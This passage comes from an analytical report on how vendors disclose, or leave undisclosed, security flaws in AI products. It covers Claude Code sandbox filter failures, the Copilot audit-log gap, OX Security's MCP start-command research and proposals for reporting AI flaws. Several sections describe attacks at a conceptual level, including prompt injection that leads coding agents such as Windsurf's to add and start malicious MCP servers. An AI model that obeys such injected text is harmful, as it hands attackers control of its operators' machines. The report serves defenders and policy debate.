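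### What the vendors could have put in a notice

The CVE model works well for these flaws. The notices would have been short, and the vendors already had most of the information they needed to write them.

| | Empty-list flaw | Hostname flaw | Audit log flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code, sandbox-runtime | Claude Code, sandbox-runtime | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Who was at risk | Users with an empty list of approved domains | Users who had approved domains with a wildcard | Organisations that relied on Copilot's audit entries |
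| End of the flaw | Version 2.0.55 | Version 2.1.88 or 2.1.90 | 17 August 2025 |
| What to check | Old network connections | Old network connections | Investigations and reports based on the log |

Microsoft could have published a CVE record without a version number, because a record can identify a hosted service by date. Anthropic had more reason than Microsoft to wait, since some Claude Code users update manually, but that reason no longer applied after 20 May, when anyone could read about the hostname flaw in the press.

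Anthropic may have published nothing about that flaw in March because of an oversight, but that can't explain why it stayed silent after journalists asked about the flaw in May. Microsoft's silence was deliberate from the start. Korman objected before the fix was complete, and the company kept to its decision.

The audit log flaw has a public number from outside the CVE Program. The AI Incident Database (2025), which collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, lists Korman's post under incident 1218. A customer who already suspects a problem could find the post there.

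## Cases in which vendors called the flaw expected behaviour

Anthropic and Microsoft repaired the network filter and the audit log, though they told few users. In other cases, a vendor changes nothing because it considers the product to be working as designed. The largest such dispute in 2026 was over MCP, the standard for connecting AI models to other software. In April, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's standard way of starting a local program lets anyone who controls a particular setting run commands on the machine. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and kept the design.

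### How a setting becomes a command

An MCP client, like a coding agent, connects to MCP servers, which are programs that give the model tools such as a search of a company's documents. Some servers run on other machines, and the client reaches them over the internet. Others run on the client's own machine and exchange text with it through STDIO (standard input/output). The client has to start a local server itself, so it reads a command from a configuration entry and has the operating system run that command.

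Many developers leave this step to MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code for Python, Java and other languages. The SDK runs the command without first checking that it starts an MCP server. If the command does something else, the SDK returns an error only after the command has run, according to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*.

Developers who write the entry for their own machines gain nothing from this, because they could have typed the same command themselves. The danger arises when a product lets someone else write the entry. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the affected products by how that can happen:

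- The product's web page accepts MCP settings from visitors, in some cases without a login
- The product allows only certain commands, but one of those commands can launch others
- Hostile text makes a coding agent edit its own MCP settings
- The web page offers no local option, but the software behind it still accepts one

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* also reports that 9 of the 11 marketplaces OX tested for sharing MCP servers accepted its trial server. This is a real but separate weakness. Installing a stranger's program is risky, and checking the start command would not make the program trustworthy.

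In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite says OX's work is worth reading but its technical finding is narrower than the headline suggests. That seems fair because, although the SDK runs any command it receives, an outsider can exploit this only through a product that passes their input to it.

### Where the figure of 200,000 came from

OX reported more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000" vulnerable installations in total. *Ox Security Report*, a flyingpenguin blog post about OX's findings, gives the first figure as 7,374 and attributes it to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. OX does not explain in its summary how it got from this figure to the larger one, which is 27 times as high.

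Some gap is plausible because Shodan can't see servers inside company networks, but those servers are also harder for an outsider to attack. Even the 7,374 may include servers whose MCP settings no outsider can change. The blog post says OX took over thousands of servers, whereas OX itself claims to have run commands on six live platforms. The 200,000 figure is therefore best treated as a rough ceiling on how many installations might have the weakness, not a count of machines an attacker could take over.

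OX's figure of 150 million downloads may count some installations twice. According to flyingpenguin, the MCP SDK for Python had 73 million downloads, and two projects that depend on it, LiteLLM and FastMCP, had 57 million and 22 million. OX probably added these numbers, which total 152 million. Installing LiteLLM or FastMCP can also download the SDK, which would add a second download to the total.

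OX found 915 publicly accessible copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, which a visitor could take over without logging in. LangFlow's developers had designed it for local use, so the people who put it on the internet share the blame. But those people had no reason to expect that a settings page would give strangers control of the server.

### Why Anthropic kept the design

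OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic described running the command as an explicit part of how these servers work and said that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this explanation comes from OX and that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected". Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's questions.

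The Model Context Protocol's own *Security Policy* is a better guide to that reasoning. It states that the SDK does not protect a local client and server from each other, because a malicious server can already run code once someone chooses to run it, and the client already controls any server it starts. This is sensible for attacks between client and server, but it doesn't settle OX's case, in which an outsider gets an honest client to start the wrong program.

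Supporters of the design also value its flexibility. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, they want MCP to remain a universal standard, so they avoid limiting what developers can run. For example, a short list of approved commands would exclude a server that a company had written in an unusual language.

OX proposed four changes. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those. The SDK could block risky commands by default, or require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before it would run a command that wasn't fixed in advance. Marketplaces could verify who had written each server. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all four.

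OX's own research weakens its case for a list of allowed commands. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had such a list and removed special characters, but OX got past both defences with an option of a permitted command. The proposal for a dangerous mode is stronger because it would have kept MCP flexible, warned developers at the moment they took the risk, and let reviewers search a product's code for uses of that mode.

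OX's claim that a change to the SDK would instantly protect everyone is too optimistic. Each product would have to adopt the new SDK, and operators would then have to install the updated product. Developers whose products deliberately let users enter commands would probably switch on the dangerous mode.

After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its documentation, which now recommends using STDIO adapters "with caution", according to a flyingpenguin post. Its author criticises Anthropic harshly throughout and promotes his own tool for running agents safely. Still, developers need to know that user input must never reach the start command, which a general call for caution doesn't make clear.

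Individual projects therefore had to fix the problem themselves. OX made more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers. It advised operators to keep these services off the public internet, run them in a sandbox, treat outside MCP settings as untrusted, and disable any affected service that had no patch unless they could keep user input away from it.

### Seventeen CVE IDs and none for the design

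OX's advisory covers 17 products with the weakness, 12 of which have a CVE ID. Each product's status comes from OX's posts, which OX has updated at least in part since April.

| Status | Products |
|---|---|
| CVE ID and a patch | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| CVE ID and a warning to users | Upsonic |
| CVE ID, reported to the vendor, no patch listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat, Windsurf |
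| CVE ID, patch status unclear | Flowise, LangBot |
| No CVE ID | LangFlow, Letta AI, three products that OX does not name |

OX found five more CVE IDs that other researchers had obtained in 2025 and 2026 for the same underlying problem, including one each for the code editor Cursor and the testing tool MCP Inspector. That makes 17 CVE IDs for individual products, but the shared design appears to have none.

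OX's main post and The Hacker News (2026) give Jaaz and Bisheng the same CVE ID, CVE-2026-33224, although they are separate products. OX's advisory lists a different ID for Jaaz, CVE-2026-30616. A Jaaz user who looked up the ID from the news would have found a record about another product.

"Patched" can also mean different things. OX lists DocsGPT as patched, while Tom's Hardware lists it as still awaiting a fix. They probably differ because, according to the advisory, DocsGPT's official website was repaired but the latest downloadable version is still affected. Letta AI had also repaired its website, but every downloadable version remained affected, and people running their own copies had no CVE ID to look up.

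LangFlow is the most worrying gap because OX rated its flaw critical in all versions, yet the advisory lists the CVE ID as unassigned. OX reported it on 11 January and did not hear directly from the maintainers until 18 March, 66 days later. A scanner that relied on CVE records could have warned an operator about Upsonic's flaw, which OX rated less severe, but not about LangFlow's.

The CVE Program's rules largely explain this pattern. Rule 4.2.14 calls for separate IDs here, because developers can use the shared specification securely by setting the command in advance. Anthropic could therefore cite the rules in its favour. An ID for the SDK would need a different basis, such as the recommendation to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. OX has an argument on that basis, because the SDK gives developers no warning and runs a command before checking whether it starts a server.

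Separate IDs identify exactly which product operators need to update, but they hide the common cause. Several researchers reported the problem one product at a time before OX connected their findings. Maintainers of another product had little reason to read a record about MCP Inspector and check their own code for the same mistake. CWE categories don't reliably group these flaws either. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), lists four CWE entries typically used to track this type of code execution.

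### What Alt Security found in November

Later research shows that MCP software has many flaws that have nothing to do with the start command. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported on 25 November that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. It had publicly identified five, all of which now had fixes:

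- One in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) server let the researchers bypass some authentication checks and perform unauthorised operations in a test account
- Three in a tool for working with code repositories could expose source code and passwords, depending on how an operator had set it up
- One in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform, could expose private networks under certain settings

Alt Security had reported the other flaws privately, and many had not yet been fixed. Matthews gives no exact total, so the unfixed share is unknown. Some reports may have been recent, because the researchers used an AI tool to speed up their search. One of them, Yuval Elbar, said the search took three days.

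Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, mainly blamed the way developers had implemented MCP, not the protocol, and said no single company was at fault. Alt Security and OX examined different problems, so her view does not necessarily contradict OX's. A missing authentication check in one server is that server's bug even if the standard is perfect. The NSA took a position between the two, describing MCP's design as flexible and underspecified, which leaves each developer to make security decisions that many get wrong.

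Responsibility for the design also moved in December 2025, when Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, about a month before OX's report. The project assigns CVE IDs through GitHub, and its policy covers flaws in the specification as well as the SDKs. A design defect could therefore receive an ID in principle, if the maintainers agreed that it was a defect.

AWS shows how one vendor can treat two MCP reports differently. OX lists an Amazon project for running MCP servers among those whose maintainers dismissed its findings as expected behaviour. Yet AWS published a bulletin, *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), about a flaw in the AWS API MCP Server, the product in which Alt Security later found a different flaw. Users can set a policy that blocks certain operations, but if the policy failed to load at start-up, the server kept running without it. This was easy to recognise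 as a vulnerability because AWS had promised a safeguard that could silently disappear, whereas no such promise covered the start command.

### The vendors' case for refusing an ID

OX names 13 products and projects whose maintainers rejected its reports, calling the behaviour expected. They include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and an NVIDIA toolkit. The maintainers of FastMCP, a widely used framework for MCP, replied that "stdio transport spawns a subprocess by design, per the MCP specification". LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, told OX that validating untrusted input was "the responsibility of the application author". Both quotes come from flyingpenguin's account of OX's report.

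Vendors have a reasonable case for calling these flaws expected behaviour. Almost every programming language has a function that runs a command, and nobody assigns that function a CVE ID. If a developer connects it to a public web form, the vulnerability is in the form. By the same reasoning, people who install an agent and connect it to their files have granted it access, and a vendor can't call every misuse of that access a flaw.

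NVIDIA's practical objection to CVE IDs for models applies here too. If every version of a product has the risk, an alert about it stays open for as long as the operator uses the product. People soon learn to ignore such an alert, and it might distract them from another that they could fix quickly.

The argument that access was granted depends on who granted it and to whom. It works well for a developer who types a command into a private configuration file, but not for LangFlow, where a stranger could supply the command without the operator's agreement. Similarly, OX reported that hostile web content could make the agent in Windsurf, an AI code editor, add a malicious server and start it without any further action by the user.

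Windsurf was the only coding agent to receive a CVE ID from OX's research. The others required at least one approval before changing the MCP settings, and their vendors considered that enough. According to flyingpenguin, Cursor replied that the user must accept the edit. Approval is a reasonable boundary if users know what they are approving, but OX found that they could approve a change without knowing its contents or purpose. The NSA adds that a server can often gain new abilities after its first approval without needing another, so the user has not consented to them.

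Vendors also defended products that run code inside a sandbox. OX accepted that a sandbox can protect other customers' data, but pointed out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or hide the source of other attacks. The vendor bears much of that harm, so the case for letting it decide is stronger.

### Three older design flaws that received IDs

Three well-known flaws in designs that many products shared all received CVE IDs. That history is hard to reconcile with the claim that a design flaw can't usefully have one.

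The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server called a resolver looks up an address and remembers the answer. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky showed how an attacker could plant a false answer and send people to the wrong site. A resolver recognised the genuine reply partly by a number with only 65,536 possible values. Kaminsky found a way to start a new lookup after each failed guess, so an attacker could keep trying.

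The vendors' patches made each resolver also choose a random port, a numbered channel for network traffic, which an attacker then had to guess as well. If an attacker can send 100 different forged replies before the genuine one arrives, the attack has an even chance of success after about 454 lookups without random ports, and after about 29 million if the resolver chooses among 64,000 ports. The patches made the attack far harder without changing the DNS protocol. CVE-2008-1447 covered the flaw across many vendors' products.

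POODLE, published in 2014 as CVE-2014-3566, was a flaw in SSL 3.0, an old protocol for encrypting web traffic. The protocol did not protect the filler bytes that complete the last block of a message. An attacker between a browser and a website could use this to recover a secret, such as a login cookie, one byte at a time. SSL 3.0 was never corrected, and operators switched it off and used newer protocols.

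Spectre, published in January 2018, affected processors from several manufacturers. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. It discards the results of a wrong prediction, but the work leaves traces in the chip's fast memory, from which another program can sometimes work out secrets. The first two variants received CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715. Updates to software and chips reduced the risk, though they sometimes slowed the processors, and existing processors still run predicted instructions early.

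These cases show that a flaw can get an ID without a clean fix, and the current rules don't require one either. They also weaken the complaint about alerts that never close. An operator could confirm that a resolver used random ports or that a website refused SSL 3.0. With Spectre, the hardware flaw remained, but Linux began to report whether each machine was vulnerable, had a mitigation or was unaffected. The operator could close the alert after doing what was possible.

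They are weaker precedents for a single ID covering MCP's design. Some DNS software already used random ports in 2008, so the protocol could be implemented securely. Under today's rule 4.2.14, each vulnerable DNS product would arguably need its own ID, as the MCP products did. POODLE is a better precedent for a shared ID because the remedy was to abandon the protocol.

### Where prompt injection differs

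Like these older flaws, prompt injection follows from a design that many products share, and vendors can reduce the risk without removing it. It differs from them in how an operator can find out which products have the flaw and whether a remedy has worked.

| Flaw | Main remedy | What an operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| DNS cache poisoning | Random ports | Whether the resolver uses them |
| POODLE | Switching off SSL 3.0 | Whether the server still accepts it |
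| Spectre | Software and chip updates | Whether the mitigations are active |
| MCP's start command | Fixed commands, no outside input | Whether an outsider can change the settings |
| Prompt injection | Fewer tools, filters, human approval | What the agent can reach, but not whether it will obey hostile text |

The products affected by prompt injection are difficult to list by version, because the same version of an assistant may be harmless in one company and dangerous in another that has connected it to incoming email and a customer database. The records for the older flaws were incomplete too, since nobody could name every product that used DNS or SSL 3.0, but a given product either accepted SSL 3.0 or it didn't.

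There is also no dependable test for whether a vendor has fixed the problem, because a measured success rate for prompt injection covers only the attacks that someone tried. If a vendor's filter blocks 99 of 100 test messages, an attacker may still find a new wording that gets through most of the time. The product would then go from fixed to vulnerable without any change to its code. The protection from random ports is easier to measure because it depends on the number of possible guesses, which an attacker can't reduce by choosing different words.

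The flaw in MCP's start command is much more like older software flaws than like prompt injection. A reviewer can trace the path from a web form to the command and check whether an outsider controls it. Prompt injection can begin the attack, as it did with Windsurf, but the product can block the final step by requiring informed approval before it starts a new server. The vendor can ship that requirement in a numbered version even if the model remains just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

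### What an ID can cover and what needs another notice

A CVE ID suits the parts of an architectural risk that someone can locate in a product and check, such as a path by which an outsider's text reaches a secret or a command, a safeguard that doesn't do what the vendor promised, or a dangerous default that a later version changes. If the MCP project had adopted OX's dangerous mode, for example, it could have named the last SDK version without that mode. Anthropic's refusal to change the design is therefore one reason the design is hard to assign a CVE ID. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a vendor could avoid an ID for an unsafe default by never improving it.

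The remaining risk comes from how systems are built. According to TechInformed, MCP's developers acknowledge in the latest specification that MCP can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and that the protocol can't enforce its own safety principles. An operator couldn't learn from a CVE record which of those paths exist in a particular company. Operators need to know which combinations of access are dangerous, what the vendor's safeguards don't cover and how to limit the damage.

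The NSA's May 2026 guidance on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a date, a document number and a version number, so an organisation can refer to it and notice when it changes. In it, the NSA warns that many of MCP's risks are not "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level", and recommends measures such as separating sensitive data from other processing. The NSA also cites CVE-2025-49596, the flaw in MCP Inspector, and gives the version that fixed it. Readers can therefore update that tool and also learn that the update doesn't make the rest of an MCP system safe.

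NSA wrote its guidance for organisations that adopt MCP, so the guidance can miss some operators who don't know that a product they bought contains MCP. Scanners also can't match general guidance to a software inventory. The vendor is better placed to tell its customers that a product uses MCP, whether outsiders can influence the start command and which settings prevent this. Anthropic, LangChain and FastMCP reasonably argued that the application's developer must control the input, but their argument depends on developers and operators knowing that they are responsible for this.

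## What operators of AI products cannot find out

An operator who hears nothing about a flaw may keep running the old version, leave stolen keys in use, or trust a design that needs permanent safeguards. Automatic updates replace the old version, but they don't replace the keys or change how the operator uses the product.

### How many installations stay exposed

Suppose a vendor fixes a serious flaw in an agent with 10,000 installations. In this invented example, 8,000 installations update automatically within 30 days and 2,000 stay on a pinned version, so after 30 days only the pinned installations still have the flaw.

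How quickly operators update pinned installations depends on whether they know about the flaw and care about it. The rates used here come from other kinds of software. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough guide for operators who haven't heard of the flaw. It tracks 832 CVEs from Java libraries into the projects that use them. In projects with no sign of Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, 72 per cent of the updates came more than 30 days after the fixed release, and 53 per cent more than 90 days after. These flaws all had CVE IDs, but most projects seem to have updated as a matter of routine. Only 12 of the 171 pull requests and issues examined mentioned the vulnerability.

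Operators who have a CVE record may respond weakly or strongly. For the weak response, the table below uses projects that show signs of using Dependabot's security updates, which propose a new version when a library has a known flaw. In those projects, the shares were 64 and 47 per cent. The strong response comes from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Abbasi's company, Qualys, analysed over a billion repair records for flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. After 28 days, 35 per cent of the affected instances were still open, and 9 per cent remained open in the long tail. Using 9 per cent for day 90 is probably optimistic.

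| Automatic updates | CVE record | Exposed after 30 days | Exposed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 1,440 | 1,060 |
| 80% | Yes, weak response | 1,280 | 940 |
| 80% | Yes, strong response | 700 | 180 |
| 20% | None | 5,760 | 4,240 |
| 20% | Yes, weak response | 5,120 | 3,760 |
| 20% | Yes, strong response | 2,800 | 720 |

The record protects M × (u − r) more installations, where M is the number that don't update automatically, and u and r are the shares of those still exposed without and with a record. If 2,000 installations don't update automatically, the record protects 880 more by day 90 when operators respond strongly and 120 more when they respond weakly, a more than sevenfold difference. Cutting the share that updates automatically from 80 to 20 per cent multiplies the benefit by four. The estimate therefore depends most on the assumption about how operators respond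 to the record.

A CVE record seems to change little for people who leave an Ollama server open to the internet. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own machines, and *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked servers running it that could be reached from the internet. For each of five CVEs, it counted the addresses whose version was older than the fix. By 13 February 2026, only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of them had upgraded in place, while 30 to 65 per cent had disappeared, though some of the missing servers may have moved behind a firewall. Another 882 to 1,796 addresses had newly appeared with versions older than the relevant fix.

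The rates also describe different groups, so part of the 880 may reflect differences between those groups rather than what their members knew. Hasan and colleagues could date an update in only 1,677 of the 44,450 cases where a project depended on a vulnerable version. Their figures leave out projects that never updated, so the true shares still exposed could be higher.

*Open or Sneaky?* (2021) found that 69 per cent of the open-source advisories it examined came out after the release that fixed the flaw, with a median delay of 25 days. An operator who first hears of a flaw 25 days after the fix has five days to act before the 30-day count.

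Some AI products update themselves and others don't, and this can differ even between copies of one product. According to Anthropic's set-up guide, Claude Code updates itself if it was installed with its own installer, but copies from Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager don't by default. Users of the "stable" channel get a version that is typically about a week old, and companies can block updates altogether. The updater in OpenClaw, another agent, is off by default, according to its *Automatic updates* documentation. Even when OpenClaw is updated, one of its release channels leaves plugins pinned to an exact version unchanged, because older installation records don't show whether the user or the software set the pin.

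Some operators deliberately delay installing new releases. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes projects that do this to defend against supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the release itself. This is a sensible precaution, but when a release silently fixes a serious flaw, operators can't tell that waiting has become the greater risk.

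### What an automatic update does not repair

In the example, 8,000 installations received the fix without any work by their operators. But all 10,000 had run the flawed version before that.

| What the operator does not know | Installations concerned | Does an automatic update help? |
|---|---|---|
| That a fix is available | 2,000 | It would, but these are pinned |
| That someone may have taken data or keys | 10,000 | No |
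| That the design needs permanent safeguards | 10,000, for as long as they use the agent | No |

Claude Code's empty-list flaw shows how the situation in the second row can happen. SecurityWeek quotes Guan's complaint that teams which had relied on the sandbox got "no notice afterwards that it had ever been off".

A notice also becomes less useful over time, because companies delete old logs. The hostname flaw in Claude Code lasted at least 162 days, from 20 October to 31 March. On the day of the fix, an operator that keeps network logs for 90 days could have checked the last 90 days of that period. By 20 May, when Guan published his research, the operator would have had logs for only 40 days of that period, and by the end of June it would have had none.

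An operator who learns of a flaw late can still lock out a thief by replacing the key, even without logs. If the operator is never notified, a copied key keeps working until it expires or someone happens to replace it.

Some safeguards are needed permanently, even after a vendor releases a fix. After Comment and Control, for example, projects still needed the approval setting even with Anthropic's partial fix. An operator who reads in a CVE record that a version fixes the flaw may relax restrictions that are still useful. These restrictions are easiest to introduce at the start, because an operator who learns about the danger a year later may have built dozens of workflows that depend on the agent's wider access.

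### Models that run on the vendor's machines

Once a vendor has fixed a hosted model for everyone, no customers are still exposed. But customers can't keep a copy of the old model, inspect the new one or compare the two. Some vendors let developers request a dated version of a model. This gives developers less stability than pinning a version of a program, because the vendor can still change the filters and tools around the model and will eventually retire the dated version.

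A fix may also weaken later. If the vendor reduces prompt injection by training the model or adjusting a filter, further training or another adjustment can undo some of the improvement. Customers would see no new version number, and even the vendor's engineers might not notice the decline unless they repeated their tests.

An operator can run its own tests with harmless trial attacks, but such tests are poor at detecting small risks. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a change by the vendor raised the rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the operator would on average see one success in 100 attempts before the change and three after it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. An attacker with thousands of targets would still benefit from the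 higher rate.

A CVE record for a hosted service can give the date of the fix, but it describes the service only as it was on that date. This is usually enough for a defect in ordinary code, such as the gap in Copilot's audit log. It is less useful to a customer who gave an agent more access because the vendor had made the model harder to hijack, since that customer also needs to know if the protection later gets worse.

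### What a CVE ID now brings with it

Even when a flaw has a CVE ID, operators may receive less information with it than before. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would enrich only selected CVE records. It reported enriching nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 records for the whole year. If NIST matched its 2025 output, it would enrich about 44 per cent of them.

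NIST also moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, and plans to enrich them as resources allow. It makes an exception for flaws known to be exploited, which it aims to enrich within one business day, according to ITPro.

NIST used to score the severity of every flaw itself, but it no longer routinely does so when the CNA has already given a score. If the CNA is the vendor, its own score may be the only one that customers see. A second score isn't always higher. NIST scored EchoLeak lower than Microsoft did, but customers could at least see that experts disagreed. A doubtful score, like the 1.8 for Claude Code's empty-list flaw, would now stand unless someone emailed NIST to ask for another.

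NIST will also reanalyse a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects its data. If Anthropic added Claude Code to the record that names only its library, for example, a scanner that relied on NIST's product data might still fail to flag Claude Code.

Even the publication dates in CVE records can be wrong. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that the errors come from a system MITRE plans to retire in 2027. Until then, an operator who wants to know how long a flaw has been public should compare the record with another source.

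Douglas McKee of Rapid7 says in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that many businesses still treat a CVE record and its enrichment as one reliable source, an assumption that "stopped being safe a while ago". In August 2026, NIST asked for advice on modernising the National Vulnerability Database, including how to connect it better with vendors' advisories, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age*. Better connections would not help with a flaw that has no advisory.

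An operator can only decide to leave a flaw unpatched after learning that it exists. Operators therefore need to know about AI flaws, even if they already have too many records and adding more would make things worse. At Black Hat, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik worried that organisations were failing to set priorities, and argued that never patching some flaws had to be an option, as Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports. She is probably right that nobody can patch everything.

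### Where else operators can look

Release notes are the most obvious substitute for an advisory, but the vendor chooses the wording. The notes for the Claude Code version that fixed the empty-list flaw described the change as a fix to "proxy DNS resolution". Users could hardly have guessed from this that the filter had failed to block anything when set to block everything. Anthropic's changelog for 18 April 2026 lists a fix for a crash in the dialog that asks for permission. This was probably an ordinary bug, but users can't tell from the entry whether the crash affected what the agent was allowed to do.

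The number of changelog entries is also a problem for anyone with an old version. About 130 versions of Claude Code came out while the hostname flaw was present. If each had ten entries, an operator catching up at the end would have had to read 1,300, and none of them mentioned the flaw.

Operators can learn more from code changes if the code is public and they have someone who can read it. Of the 832 fixes that Hasan and colleagues studied, 43 per cent contained no link or reference to information about the vulnerability. Customers of hosted services normally have no code to read.

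Advisories on GitHub are easier to use because people can subscribe to them and tools can match them to libraries. They also cover some flaws that the CVE list doesn't. *Open or Sneaky?* reports that about 27 per cent of the 2,527 advisories published after a fix had no CVE ID, so someone who watched only CVE records would have missed nearly 680 of them. But a vendor or maintainer still has to write the advisory, and an advisory about a library may never reach the users of a product that contains that library.

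Operators can learn about a model's general weaknesses from a system card, a document that some developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. It may report how often trial prompt injections succeeded, which can help an operator decide how much access to give an agent. But it normally covers the model at launch, not flaws found later in the software around it.

Researchers' posts often include details vendors leave out, including the dates and settings an operator needs to judge its own exposure. But they can come late, as when Guan's post on the hostname flaw appeared 50 days after the fix. Researchers' posts also cover only flaws whose finders are free to publish.

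A large customer can ask for notice in its contract, but a clause that covers only confirmed breaches would not apply to a flaw that nobody has investigated. A more useful clause would cover any fixed flaw that could have exposed the customer's data, and require the vendor to give the dates, the affected settings and the logs worth checking. Small customers usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and users of free software may have no contract that promises them anything.

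### Evidence of attacks

The harm from this silence is mostly inferred. Exposed operators could have suffered the damage described above, but neither Guan nor Korman documented an attack on a customer through the flaws they reported, and the vendors have not confirmed one.

The lack of confirmed attacks is only mildly reassuring. CISA's list of exploited flaws includes only those with a CVE ID, so an attack through an unnumbered flaw can't appear there. Operators who don't know about a flaw have no reason to search for signs that someone used it. Someone using a stolen key that still works can also look much like an ordinary user.

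Attacks on published flaws are better recorded. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and repair software flaws, also examined a decade of public vulnerability records and exploitation data. It found that the time from disclosure to attack "has not shifted noticeably so far". This is some evidence that AI has not yet made announcing a flaw much more dangerous, despite demonstrations such as Anand's half-hour exploit. Operators can't learn much from it about flaws that nobody announced.

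The closest evidence on how security teams handle flaws covers those they could look up. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. A vendor could reasonably ask whether another notice would help if most organisations are this slow to fix the flaws on that list.

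Some operators are much faster than the median. In the data Abbasi describes, defenders patched 63.7 million instances, about 12 per cent of the total, in 2025 before CISA had listed the flaws. They had the same disclosures and advisories as everyone else and acted on them sooner. A silent fix comes with no disclosure or advisory, so the operators most likely to act early lose the chance to do so.

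Acting on a notice costs operators money. To use invented figures, suppose checking logs and replacing keys takes $100 of staff time per installation, and a stolen key that nobody replaces leads to a loss of $50,000. If the check would prevent that loss, it pays for itself when more than one installation in 500 has had a key stolen. An operator who doesn't know about the flaw can't make this calculation. A precise notice also lowers the cost, because operators who don't use the risky setting can skip the check. If only one installation in ten used it, the cost of checking in the earlier example would fall from $1 million to about $100,000.

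## Proposed and legally required ways to report AI flaws

The CVE Program only recommends that vendors disclose flaws, so a vendor that stays silent about an AI flaw usually breaks no rule. Researchers have proposed new channels and databases for reporting such flaws, and the European Union has passed a law that will require many vendors to publish the flaws they fix. Most of the researchers' proposals make it easier for finders to report flaws, but few require anyone to tell operators.

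### Judging a flaw against the vendor's own description

The CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) instead proposes judging each AI system against its vendor's description of it. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the system's stated "intent and scope". The vendor would publish the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that accompanies a model. The "intent" part would cover what the system is for and how well it should work, with numbers where possible. The "scope" part would list known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year.

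The process has four steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor a report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how it contradicts the card, and includes sample inputs and outputs
2. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card
3. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data
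4. An accepted flaw goes on a list called Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), modelled on the CVE list

The samples matter because models make some mistakes even when they work as intended. Suppose that, according to its card, a filter misses no more than 10 per cent of harmful requests. A tester who sends 100 randomly chosen harmful requests and sees 20 get through has strong evidence of a flaw, because a filter that missed 10 per cent would let through 20 or more in only about one in 500 such tests. But if the tester sent 1,000 requests and reported only the 20 that got through, the filter would have missed just 2 per cent, well within the stated limit.

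The panel is the main improvement on an ordinary bounty, where the vendor often makes the final decision. Cattell and colleagues also propose keeping the samples from accepted reports and rerunning them periodically, since a flaw fixed in one version of a model can return in the next. If the vendor published the results, this could help customers of a hosted model, who have no old copy to compare with the new one.

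The vendor writes the card, which is a serious weakness. One of the paper's example scope statements puts prompt injection out of scope for a model with no protections. A vendor could use such a statement to reject most reports about a hijacked agent. Operators could at least read the exclusion before buying the product, and the panel could still recommend disclosure if the use was common and the harm serious. But Cattell and colleagues don't specify how common a use must be, set no deadline for publication and give the panel no legal power over a vendor that ignores it.

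### The pilot at a hacking conference

AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* acknowledged that its proposed process was untested. The test came in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In two days they produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. To win, a participant had to show that OLMo's documentation needed to change.

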